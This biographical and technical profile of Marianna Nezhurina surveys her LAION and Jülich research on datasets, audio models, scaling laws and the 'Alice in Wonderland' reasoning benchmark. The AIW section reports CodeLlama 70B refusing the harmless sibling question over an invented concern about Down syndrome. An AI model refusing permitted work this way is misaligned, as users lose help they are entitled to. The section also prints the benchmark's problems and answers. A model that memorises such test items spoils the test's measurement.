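# Marianna Nezhurina: work on evaluating and training open AI models at LAION and Jülich

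## Early projects and the move to LAION and Jülich, 2022 to early 2024

Marianna Nezhurina is a machine-learning researcher and doctoral student at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany and the University of Tübingen. She also belongs to LAION, a network that builds open AI models and datasets. Her best-known work is the 2024 paper *Alice in Wonderland*, written with three co-authors, which showed that leading language models failed a simple question about brothers and sisters. Much of her other work is about training data and how to tell whether one model or dataset is better than another.

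A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and carry out written tasks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, uses a broad dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Most large language models are foundation models, as are many image and sound models.

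Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A good score is supposed to be evidence of generalization, meaning that the model handles new cases of a problem as well as those in its training data. The score is weak evidence if the training data already included the test questions. Outsiders can check for that properly only when the developer publishes the data, which many developers don't do.

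### LAION and the Jülich centre

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit organisation. Its first dataset was an attempt to recreate the 400 million captioned images that OpenAI had used to train CLIP, a model that links images with text. OpenAI had published the model but not the images. LAION's developers searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for images with text descriptions, and used CLIP to discard pairs in which the text did not match the picture. They released the result, LAION-400M, in August 2021. LAION-5B, with more than five billion pairs, followed in March 2022 and became training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

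LAION's *Team* page names five founders: Christoph Schuhmann, Jenia Jitsev, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk. It lists Theo Coombes, Mehdi Cherti and Aarush Katta as founding members. Their backgrounds include physics, electronics and epidemiology.

Publishing data at this scale also exposed its faults. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M, and released a cleaned version of the former, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

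Training models on the data that links lead to takes much more computing than collecting the links. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of the large public research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, runs some of Europe's biggest computers for science. One of them, JUWELS Booster, supplied the computing for OpenGPT-X, a project to build European language models. The newer JUPITER has about 6,000 nodes with four NVIDIA Grace-Hopper chips each, according to Jülich slides in Regione Emilia-Romagna's *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*. The slides give its speed as 80 exaflop/s, or 80 billion billion operations a second, at the low numerical precision that much AI work can tolerate. Berberich (2025), in *FZJ Overview and Plans*, presented the machine as the arrival of exascale computing in Europe, meaning speeds of at least one exaflop/s.

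*LAIONSynthScale Factory*, a project of the European Union's supercomputing body EuroHPC JU, illustrates why an open network needs such a partner. The project's team includes members of LAION and the Jülich centre. One work package alone, which tests new datasets by training models on them, has a budget of about 1.7 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips.

Jitsev is LAION's scientific lead and also heads the Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab at Jülich, where Nezhurina is a doctoral student and Cherti a researcher. The profile *Jenia Jitsev* from Helmholtz, the association of research centres to which Jülich belongs, describes the aim as open foundation models that are easier to scale and that other people can reproduce. That includes being open about which data went into a model and how its makers trained and tested it. Jitsev also studies how to verify that a foundation model works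 correctly across many different uses, a recurring theme in the papers Nezhurina later wrote with him.

### BigBIO

Nezhurina's earliest listed paper came out of BigScience, a year-long workshop on large language models with more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries. Its biomedical group had found existing labelled data tedious to use. Medical and biological researchers had labelled well over a hundred text collections, for instance by marking drug and disease names or pairing questions with answers. The collections came in many file formats, which their makers followed inconsistently, so anyone who wanted to train or test one model on several collections might first have to write a conversion script for each. About a quarter of the collections the group eventually gathered also had no known licence.

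*BigBIO* (Weber, Altay and colleagues, 2022) is a shared library of data loaders, small programs that each fetch one dataset and present it in two forms. One form stays as close as possible to the original. The other puts the same content into one of six common layouts, such as question answering or pairs of texts, so that a single script can read every dataset of that type. The library contains the loaders and leaves the data with its owners. This matters in medicine because 21 of the first 126 datasets require special permission. Users who have it point the loader to a local copy.

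Volunteers wrote most of the loaders in a hackathon, which the call for participants scheduled for 2 to 15 April 2022 (BigBIO, 2022). By the end, 48 participants had produced loaders for 126 of the catalogue's 174 datasets, and another 18 were still in quality control. Anyone who contributed three or more loaders that passed the tests became a co-author. Nezhurina is on the author list without either of the marks that identify the organisers, so by that rule she wrote at least three.

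The tests were fairly strict. For example, if a dataset placed the name of a disease at certain character positions in a document, a program checked that those characters spelled the name. Weber and colleagues still found a significant number of bugs in loaders that reviewers had already accepted. They found them by using the library for two trial studies, in which some scores were far higher or lower than expected.

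In the first study they gave ten language models five biomedical tasks with no worked examples. Only the T0 family, whose developers had fine-tuned it on many tasks phrased as written prompts, beat the trivial strategy of always giving the most common answer. T0++, the version trained on the most prompted tasks, was the best of the family overall. It averaged 89% on the yes-or-no questions of the BioASQ benchmark, where the trivial strategy gets about 67%. Training on biomedical text did not bring the other models above the trivial strategy.

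The second study trained one model on 107 tasks at once. It scored between 1.5 and 11.2 points below the best comparable model, and fine-tuning on each test task narrowed the gap to about three points at most. The library reduced the work needed for the experiment, from as many as 67 conversion scripts to eight, but the experiment did not produce a better model. Of the 126 datasets in the collection, 103 were in English.

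Nezhurina's affiliation on the paper is Kuban State University of Technology, in southern Russia. Public sources don't give her earlier degrees or the date she began her doctorate.

### From audio data to MusicLDM

Her next documented project was a LAION one, though her name was missing from it for a while. In *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) aimed to do for sound what CLIP had done for images. They released LAION-Audio-630K, a dataset of 633,526 audio clips with matching text, totaling 4,325 hours, from eight public web sources. The largest earlier dataset in their comparison had 52,904 pairs.

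They then trained a model called CLAP, which has one encoder that turns an audio clip into a list of 512 numbers and another that does the same for a text. Within each batch of pairs, training raises the similarity between each clip and its own text relative to the other texts, and between each text and its own clip relative to the other clips. The trained model can sort sounds into categories it wasn't trained on. A user writes a sentence for each category, such as "the sound of rain", and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the clip's. The best version classified 91.0% of clips correctly this way on ESC-50, a benchmark of everyday sounds, compared with 82.6% for the best earlier model in the same setting.

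It is harder to say how much of this was due to the new dataset. When Wu and colleagues added it to two smaller training sets, the share of text queries for which the right clip came first rose from 12.0% to 15.6% on the Clotho benchmark but fell from 36.7% to 32.7% on AudioCaps. They think the AudioCaps score fell because that benchmark resembles the data the audio encoder had already learned from, and the more varied clips pulled the model away from it. That seems plausible. Looking at only one of the two benchmarks would therefore have given the wrong idea of what the dataset does.

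The 2023 conference version of the paper did not list Nezhurina as an author. A later version lists her fifth of seven authors, with a footnote acknowledging "her contribution to the LAION-Audio-630K collection". It gives her affiliations as LAION and Mila, the Quebec AI institute at the Université de Montréal. The Mila affiliation is hard to interpret because three of the four joint first authors were at Mila, but LAION mentions no position in Montreal in its short description of her, and her next paper lists only LAION.

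That next paper was *MusicLDM* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and five of its six authors also appear on the later version of the audio paper. It moved from matching sound with text to generating music from a written description. MusicLDM is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to remove noise. During training, the program adds random noise to a compressed version of a music clip, and the model predicts that noise. Training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make new music, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by CLAP's numbers for the written description. Two further components turn the compressed output into audible sound.

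Little suitable training data existed. The team had 2.8 million pairs of text and audio, about 20,000 hours, to retrain CLAP, but only about 9,000 pairs of text and music to train the generator. A model trained on so few examples may memorise them and produce something close to an existing recording. This is a legal problem as well as an artistic one, because music copyright holders defend their rights vigorously.

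The remedy adapts an older technique called mixup, which blends pairs of training examples into new ones. Two songs played on top of each other usually make a mess, because their tempos differ and their beats fall in different places. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a beat-tracking program over every track to find its tempo and its downbeats, the first beats of the bars. They sorted the tracks into groups of similar tempo, paired tracks only within a group, and shifted each pair so that the blend began on a downbeat. Then they combined the two aligned clips, x₁ and x₂, by a weighted sum:

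x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 5. Its values cluster around one half, so both songs are clearly present in most blends. The model trains on music that lies between existing songs, so it gains less from memorizing any one of them.

The method has two versions. Beat-synchronous audio mixup adds the sound waves directly. This is simple, but the sum of two recordings may not sound like music, even when their beats are aligned. Beat-synchronous latent mixup compresses both clips, blends the compressed versions with the same formula, and decodes the blend back into sound so that CLAP can process it. The result should stay closer to real music because the compression was learned from music, but the decoding takes more computing, and the method can fail where the compression is poor.

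Chen and colleagues report that mixup substantially reduced copying, and that MusicLDM with mixup also produced better sound and matched the written description more closely. It outperformed earlier systems in listening tests and on automatic measures. The evidence on copying is weaker because the new measures of novelty rely on CLAP, the same kind of model that steers the generator. A resemblance that CLAP doesn't detect, perhaps a borrowed melody in a different arrangement, could therefore be counted as novelty.

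Chen and colleagues posted the paper on 3 August 2023, and a conference version followed in 2024. Nezhurina is the fourth author, after three joint first authors.

### First papers with Jitsev

dblp's *Marianna Nezhurina* page, part of a bibliography of computer science, shows no paper with Jitsev before March 2024. The first is *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, a study of how to predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. It has 23 authors, with Nezhurina twelfth and Jitsev fourteenth, so it says little about how closely the two were working together.

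The Alice study, which came three months later, has only four authors, all LAION members and three of them in Jitsev's lab. Nezhurina is listed first and Jitsev last, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher in machine learning. The two have often kept that order in later papers from the lab. In the same month as the Alice study, both also appeared well down the long author list of *DataComp-LM*, a project on training data for language models. Ludwig Schmidt, a LAION member and now a professor at Stanford, co-wrote that paper and the one from March.

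Nezhurina continued to take part in large joint projects. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, lists her in about a dozen groups, including LAION, Jitsev's lab, a chemistry project and a BigScience group for libraries, archives and museums.

The exact date of the move to Jülich is unclear from this evidence. Nezhurina was already publishing under LAION's name in August 2023, and Jitsev was one of LAION's founders, so the two may well have worked together for some months before their first joint paper.

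## The "Alice in Wonderland" study and its revision, 2024 to 2026

Nezhurina's best-known paper is based on a question that begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and then asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because each brother has the same M sisters as Alice, plus Alice herself. If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, for example, each brother has 7 sisters. The number of brothers makes no difference. The tempting mistake is to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

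In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) called this the AIW problem. They had been looking at olympiad tasks for children aged 7 to 10 and wanted something even easier. They expected most leading language models to solve it, but most failed the first case they tried, with 4 brothers and 1 sister.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, credits Nezhurina with discovering the problem and running the first experiments. She also wrote much of the code for running and scoring the tests. Jitsev led the project and ran a large share of the later experiments. Mehdi Cherti arranged access to the models and wrote part of the code. He and Lucia Cipolina-Kun, who is affiliated with Bristol, ran experiments and collected data.

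### How the test works

The main test uses four variations of the problem:

- Variation 1: 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer 7)
- Variation 2: 2 sisters and 4 brothers (answer 3)
- Variation 3: 4 sisters and 1 brother (answer 5)
- Variation 4: 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer 2)

The team chose the numbers so that a model would rarely get the right answer by just adding or multiplying them. Only variation 3 allows this, since 4 + 1 gives the correct answer, 5.

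One of three instructions follows the question. The "standard" prompt asks the model to solve the problem and give its answer in a fixed format that a program can read. The "thinking" prompt also tells it to think carefully and double-check its work. The "restricted" prompt allows only the final answer. If a result holds for all three, the wording of the instruction probably didn't cause it.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The team therefore ran each combination of model, variation and prompt at least 30 times, and often 60. The correct response rate is the number of correct answers, X, divided by the number of trials, n:

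p̂ = X / n

Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in this estimate, is

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The standard error is largest when p̂ is one half. With 60 trials, that maximum is √(0.25 / 60), or about 0.065, so the standard error of the difference between two such rates is at most about 0.09. GPT-4's rate was close to 0 on variation 3 and close to 1 on variation 4, a gap roughly ten times that size. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, and the same pattern appeared with all three prompts.

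It is less clear what caused GPT-4's performance to vary. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the variations as differing only in their numbers, but the order of brothers and sisters changes as well. Variations 3 and 4 both mention a 4 and then a 1, but the 4 counts sisters in one and brothers in the other. Neither the order nor the numbers should make the problem harder for anyone who understands the family relationships, so the finding of fragility holds in either case.

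Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, may also partly explain the size of the swing. The team used 0.1, which makes a model pick its likeliest next word nearly every time. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would choose the right number 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, a ratio of 1.5. At temperature 0.1, that ratio is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58, and the model is right 98% of the time. A modest shift in the model's preferences could therefore look like a change from failure to success. The team also tried other settings and found the same main pattern.

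### What the 2024 models got wrong

In the June 2024 preprint, many models never answered correctly, and most had a correct-answer rate well below 0.2. In the journal version, which averages over the prompts that let models write freely, the rates were 0.589 for GPT-4o, 0.507 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.480 for GPT-4. Every other conventional model in that comparison was below 0.4.

This was hard to predict from their benchmark scores. Cohere's Command R+ scored 76% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, but 0% on the AIW problem. Llama 3 70B scored 93% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, but 5% on AIW. Its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, scored lower on GSM8K (57%) but higher on AIW (30%).

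The models might have failed for a trivial reason, such as trouble processing numbers or sibling relationships. To check, the team wrote three control problems, called AIW Light, which keep the original first sentence but change the question.

The first question is how many brothers Alice's sister has. The answer is N and needs no arithmetic, so a correct answer shows that the model can use the fact that sisters share their brothers. The second is how many siblings Alice has, which is N + M. A correct answer shows that the model can choose and carry out an addition about a family. The third is how many girls there are in total, which is M + 1. The model must recognise from the word "she" that Alice is a girl and then add her to her sisters.

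Most models did well on all three controls, including some that had failed the AIW problem completely, and the large differences between variations mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control because it has the same answer as the AIW problem and needs the same sum. The AIW problem adds only the step of taking the brother's viewpoint and counting Alice among his sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models can do the basic operations but don't reliably recognise the structure of the problem. A narrower explanation is that they have trouble with the change of viewpoint, but GPT-4 managed that change almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another.

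The models often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers. Llama 3 70B called the question "a classic lateral thinking puzzle" and counted Alice as her own sister. Command R+ described a wrong answer as "definitive". CodeLlama 70B refused to answer, citing concern for a person with Down syndrome, although the question mentioned no such person.

Asking the models to check their work helped little. In one response to the "thinking" prompt, Claude 3 Opus wrote that it had double-checked its reasoning and found no mistakes, then answered 4 to variation 3. Nezhurina and colleagues also urged models to reconsider in longer exchanges. They report that most of these attempts failed but give no failure rate, so this part of the evidence consists mainly of examples.

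The evidence is firmer against majority voting, in which a user asks the same question many times and takes the most common answer. On variation 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave the wrong answer, 4, most often over 60 trials. Voting lowers accuracy in such cases. If a model correctly answers 5 in 30% of runs and answers 4 in the other 70%, a vote over many runs will return 4 nearly every time.

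Nezhurina also wrote a harder problem, AIW+, which asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. In one variation Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has 6 nephews and nieces, and her father's brother has 5 nephews and nieces as well as 2 sons. Three of the 6 on the mother's side are Alice and her siblings, which leaves 3 cousins. On the father's side, 5 − 3 + 2 gives another 4, so the total is 7. With X and Y for the two counts of nephews and nieces and K for the uncle's own children, the general answer is

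(X − (M + N + 1)) + (Y − (M + N + 1) + K)

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 0.2 on this problem.

### From preprint to journal article

The June 2024 preprint was subtitled "Simple Tasks Showing Complete Reasoning Breakdown in State-Of-the-Art Large Language Models". Jülich followed it with a press release on 23 July, which Helmholtz reprinted as *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown*. The release noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. It quoted Jitsev as saying that the team was "being overwhelmed by discussions and inquiries", and linked to a debate on the forum Hacker News. Despite its headline, the release was more careful than the preprint's subtitle, describing the models as having a latent ability to do basic reasoning that they could not use consistently.

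The team kept testing new models as they came out. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both reasoning models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1-mini did better than o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. But on AIW+, o1-preview scored close to 1 on every variation, while o1-mini averaged close to 0.

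Since o1-preview had solved every earlier version, Jitsev wrote another, AIW Colleague Circles, about two groups of colleagues who have one member in common. o1-preview's rate of correct answers was below 0.6 on one variation and above 0.8 on another. The later o3-mini's rate fell from above 0.9 on one variation to below 0.1 on another that differed by only one number.

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, came out in January 2025. By then the original problem had been public for months, so Nezhurina and colleagues tested R1 and similar models on other versions. One of these, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares some of the rates on AIW Friends with scores on AIME and on MATH-500, another benchmark of difficult math problems. The distilled models are smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning.

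| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.890 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.700 | 0.945 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.636 | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.003 |

Averaged over AIW Friends and the two harder problems, the largest conventional models had success rates well below 0.2, while most of the larger open reasoning models reached between 0.3 and 0.6. Fairly little training could be enough for this improvement. S1.1-32B, which its developers fine-tuned on only about 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning, did better than R1 on AIW Friends. Yet R1's success rate still varied strongly among the six variations of that problem. The distilled Qwen model almost never solved it, though its benchmark scores were close to those of the distilled Llama model.

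*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in January 2026. The new title replaces "complete reasoning breakdown" with "generalization deficits". The 2024 abstract described a dramatic breakdown of reasoning in models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The new abstract also covers reasoning models and reports that they perform clearly better. It gives more weight to fluctuations between variations of the problem than to low average scores. This strengthens the argument, because difficulty alone can explain a low average but not a swing in scores between equally hard variations.

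### Objections

The question has more than one possible answer if some of the children are half-siblings, because Alice's brother may not share all her sisters. The team assumes that all the children have the same parents, as most readers surely would. AIW Friends removes the ambiguity by stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends, and the rates still varied widely. The ambiguity is also the same in all four variations, so it can't explain why a model solves one and fails another.

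In a later revision of the preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues added to the problem a statement that Alice is female, which the word "she" already implies. Average correct response rates rose, most of all for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The team counts this as further evidence of fragility, though the original wording may also have given the models a weaker hint than it gives a person. Large differences between variations remained, with GPT-4o still close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 and far lower on the other two.

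AIW+ is easier to fault because, in everyday English, a man's nephews and nieces can include those on his wife's side, and then the answer no longer follows from the numbers given. But o1-preview solved it almost every time, so the intended reading can't be very hard to find.

A more serious limitation is the small number of templates. All of them are about who belongs to which group, and in most of them the typical mistake is to forget one person. The team was also looking for a simple problem that models would fail, so the failure rate on AIW doesn't measure how often the same models fail on simple problems in general. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of diversity a key limitation and suggest generating many more kinds of problem with a program.

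The Alice team compared AIW with GSM-Symbolic, a test that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, which varies GSM8K questions in much the same way. GPT-4o's results varied by only 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic, against 0.67 on AIW. The team suspects that models had already seen GSM8K questions in training. The AIW problem may also be unusually likely to trip models up, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

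The journal version also doesn't report any test on people. It says that adults, and arguably even children, can solve the problem easily. That is hard to doubt for adults who have a moment to think. But answering M is an easy mistake for people too, and without a human error rate nobody can say how large the gap between people and models was.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, shortly after the AIW problem became public, and it solved nearly every variation. It did much worse on AIW Extended, a similar problem about Alice and her brother Bob that the team had not yet published. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its rate of correct answers rose from near 0 to near 1 on most variations of the original but stayed poor on AIW Extended.

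The experiment shows that leakage could have this effect, but not that Anthropic trained on the problem, which the team presents only as a hypothesis. The team found that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, before the problem was public, also did much worse on AIW Extended than on the original. This weakens the hypothesis, because some of the gap may have nothing to do with leakage.

"Complete breakdown" was too strong even in 2024, because the preprint reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reached the right answer by correct reasoning. The journal version more accurately describes reasoning in these models as something that can work but is fragile. This description fits a model that succeeds nearly every time on one variation of a problem and almost never on the next.

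### Public claims and later tests

Nezhurina made most of her documented claims about what AI can do in papers with co-authors. The broadest is in the journal version's impact statement, which says that current models "are not capable of strong generalization and robust reasoning". This goes further than the experiments, since the newest of the paper's core test models, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, a year before publication. The paper also calls reasoning models a promising direction and recommends that benchmark designers try to disprove claims about a model's abilities by looking for cases where it fails.

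The 2024 preprint described models with weak basic reasoning as "inherently unsafe", but the journal version leaves this out. The remark, by four authors, is about unreliable reasoning and doesn't establish Nezhurina's own view of the risks of AI.

*Game Reasoning Arena* (August 2025) tests models by having them play games. A game can reach positions that no one has written down before, so memorised answers help less than they do on a fixed list of questions.

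The AIW scores from 2024 are out of date, but a recent benchmark tests newer models for a similar weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test overlaps only partly with the AIW problem, which is pure text. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann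 Hypothesis*.

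## Comparing models and datasets fairly, 2024 to 2026

Published models usually differ in several ways at once. A new language model may be larger than an older one, trained on different data, and trained with far more compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). If it also scores higher, the score alone doesn't show which of these differences helped. In much of her work since 2024, Nezhurina tries to separate the effects of these differences by changing one thing at a time and comparing models at equal compute.

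One small experiment is rarely enough to compare two methods, because the one that performs better at a small scale can perform worse at a large scale. Researchers therefore use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data or training compute.

Nezhurina took part in two large group projects on these questions in 2024. The March paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, is about models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Researchers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter give the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often use many more because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run afterwards. The paper's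 main result is that scaling laws remain reliable for such models and can also predict their scores on benchmark tasks.

*DataComp-LM* followed in June, and dblp lists Nezhurina 21st of its 59 authors. It is a testbed for choosing training data, in which every participant starts from the same pool of Common Crawl text, decides what to keep, and trains and tests a model by a fixed procedure. Differences in the scores should therefore come from the choice of text. The project's own dataset, DCLM-baseline, became one of the reference datasets in Nezhurina's later work.

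### Scaling laws for CLIP and MaMMUT

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models that link images with text, CLIP and MaMMUT, on three open datasets. Nezhurina was first author, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

CLIP learns to match images with captions, in the same way that CLAP matches sounds with text. MaMMUT does this too, but it also learns to write captions. Its text component processes each caption twice, once as a whole for the matching task and once word by word, predicting each word from the image and the words before it. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, or measures of error:

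L = L(matching) + L(captioning)

Because of its extra task, MaMMUT needs about 20% more compute per image-caption pair than CLIP at the L/14 size. Comparing the two models at equal numbers of pairs would therefore favour MaMMUT.

The team used 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion pairs. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate, the size of each training step, because a badly tuned small model would distort the curve. For each level of compute they kept the model with the lowest error and fitted this formula:

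L(C) = A(C + B)^(−α) + E

Here L is the error rate and C is training compute in billions of operations. A and α determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. B makes the curve level off at very small scales, where a model performs no better than chance. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute.

The main test was ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 categories. The models were not trained on its labels and picked the category whose written description best matched each photo. The table gives the values fitted for training on the DataComp-1.4B dataset and the error rates that follow from them.

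| | A | α | E | Error at 10^19 operations | Error at 10^20 | Error at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.9 | 0.227 | 0.111 | 42% | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| MaMMUT | 80.0 | 0.233 | 0.076 | 45% | 29.5% | 20.4% |

CLIP is better at small scales and MaMMUT at large ones. Anyone who compared them only at 10^19 operations would pick the wrong method for a large model. On ImageNet, MaMMUT overtook CLIP between 10^19 and 10^20 operations for all three datasets. It also overtook CLIP at finding the image that belongs to a caption and at segmentation (labelling each part of an image).

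To check the formula, the team fitted it only to runs below 2.5 × 10^20 operations and used it to predict the ImageNet accuracy of six larger ones. The predictions were off by at most 1.4 percentage points, but four of the six measured values fell outside the 95% confidence intervals, so the intervals were too narrow. For the largest models, MaMMUT's measured lead was 1.0 points, compared with a predicted 2.4.

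The team then trained openMaMMUT-L/14 at a larger scale, on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp-1.4B. It reached 80.3% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for a CLIP model of the same size that the DataComp team had trained on the same number of samples. The scaling laws had predicted 82.0% for MaMMUT and 79.6% for CLIP. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute MaMMUT's shortfall to repetition, since the dataset has only 1.4 billion pairs and training used each about nine times. But the CLIP model's training repeated them just as often and it fell only 0.4 points short, so either repetition hurts MaMMUT more or its scaling law overestimated its accuracy.

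Tests of related models give some idea of why MaMMUT does well. Cap, which learns only to write captions, did worse than CLIP, so captioning seems to help when added to matching but not when it replaces matching. MaMMUT also beat CoCa, which combines the same two tasks in a more complicated design. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different matching loss, showed no advantage over CLIP when both trained on the same data, although its developers had presented it as an improvement. The best-known SigLIP models had trained on a much larger closed dataset, so their scores could not show whether the new loss was better.

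#### Which dataset was best

Training on DataComp-1.4B gave better ImageNet results than training on Re-LAION-1.4B, a subset of LAION's cleaned image collection. Re-LAION gave equal or slightly better results on MS-COCO, a benchmark for matching images and captions. DFN-1.4B outperformed both datasets on both tests with either CLIP or MaMMUT, which is one of the paper's two main findings in the conference abstract.

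I'd be cautious about that ranking for two reasons.

The team trained on at most about 300 million samples from DFN, a tenth of the maximum for the other datasets, so the DFN curve covers a shorter range. The selection method matters more, because DFN's makers chose its pairs with a filtering model they had fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the benchmarks used in the comparison. The filter may therefore favour images and captions that resemble those in the tests.

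An earlier study of CLIP by Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) fitted scaling laws from only three amounts of data, the largest of which repeated each image-caption pair about 17 times. It found that OpenAI's closed dataset was better for classification and LAION's was better for matching images with captions. The denser measurements from 2025 gave the same result, which is some evidence that such comparisons don't depend on the details of the fit.

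#### Cost and limits of the method

The scaling-law experiments took about 2.27 million GPU hours. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards zero by a planned end, so each amount of data needs its own run. With a constant learning rate, one long run can supply measurements at many points. The team reports a saving of 98%, but its totals for DataComp-1.4B, 372,000 GPU hours instead of 1.03 million, amount to a saving of about 64%.

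The constant-rate fits agree on where MaMMUT overtakes CLIP but differ on what happens at higher compute. In these fits, the error remaining with unlimited compute is 19.8% for MaMMUT and 12.1% for CLIP, the reverse of the order in the table. Taken literally, they imply that CLIP would regain the lead at around 10^22 operations, several times the compute of the largest run. The data probably don't determine these limits well, so the comparison is much more reliable near the measured range than far beyond it.

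Nezhurina developed most of the fitting procedure, calculated the predictions and confidence intervals, and did most of the data analysis. Cherti and Jitsev led the project and ran the main scaling experiments, and Jitsev trained openMaMMUT-L/14. According to LAION's *News & releases*, Nezhurina also co-authored the LAION-Audio-XL dataset and the CLAP2 family of five models, which extend the approach to sound.

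### Reference baselines for language models

Few groups have the compute to run a full scaling-law study for every new dataset. Open-sci-ref is a less compute-intensive alternative for language models. It provides fully documented, openly released models as reference baselines for measuring a new dataset or method. The work came from Open-Sci, a collective that grew out of LAION, and OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded language-model project. The two announced the release jointly (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

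Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) released version 0.01 in August 2025 and posted the accompanying paper, *Open-sci-ref-0.01*, on 10 September. Nezhurina built most of the data processing and training infrastructure and wrote evaluation code, while Jitsev designed the experiments and ran a large share of the training. In 2026, *open-sci-ref-0.02* expanded the comparison, with Nezhurina, Harsh Raj and Victor May as joint first authors.

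Version 0.02 has models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. The team trained each size on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets, and extended the largest model to 1 trillion tokens on the three strongest datasets. They used the same training recipe, method of splitting text into tokens and 11 tests throughout. Another group can train a model on its own data with this recipe and compare it directly with the published ones, including the many versions saved during training.

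The training compute of a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 covers the operations needed per parameter to process a token and work out how to adjust the model. For 1.7 billion parameters, this gives about 10 billion operations per token. Multiplying by 300 billion tokens gives about 3 × 10^21 operations, and 1 trillion tokens take about 10^22. These totals aren't directly comparable with those for CLIP and MaMMUT, which leave out the work of adjusting the model.

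Because a badly trained baseline would make almost any new method look good, the team compared its recipe with an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, trained on 350 billion tokens of the filtered web dataset FineWeb-Edu. The open-sci-ref model averaged 0.567 on the 11 tests after training on 300 billion tokens of the same dataset, while the Hugging Face model averaged 0.541.

Three of the nine datasets, CommonCorpus-en, Comma-0.1 and MixtureVitae, emphasize text that is free to reuse. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) introduced MixtureVitae in *MIXTUREVITAE*, with Nezhurina as fourth author. The table shows some of the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters. MMLU and CommonsenseQA are two of the 11 tests. SmolLM2 and EuroLLM are outside models, trained on their own data with their own recipes.

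| Dataset or outside model | Tokens | Compute (10^21 operations) | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
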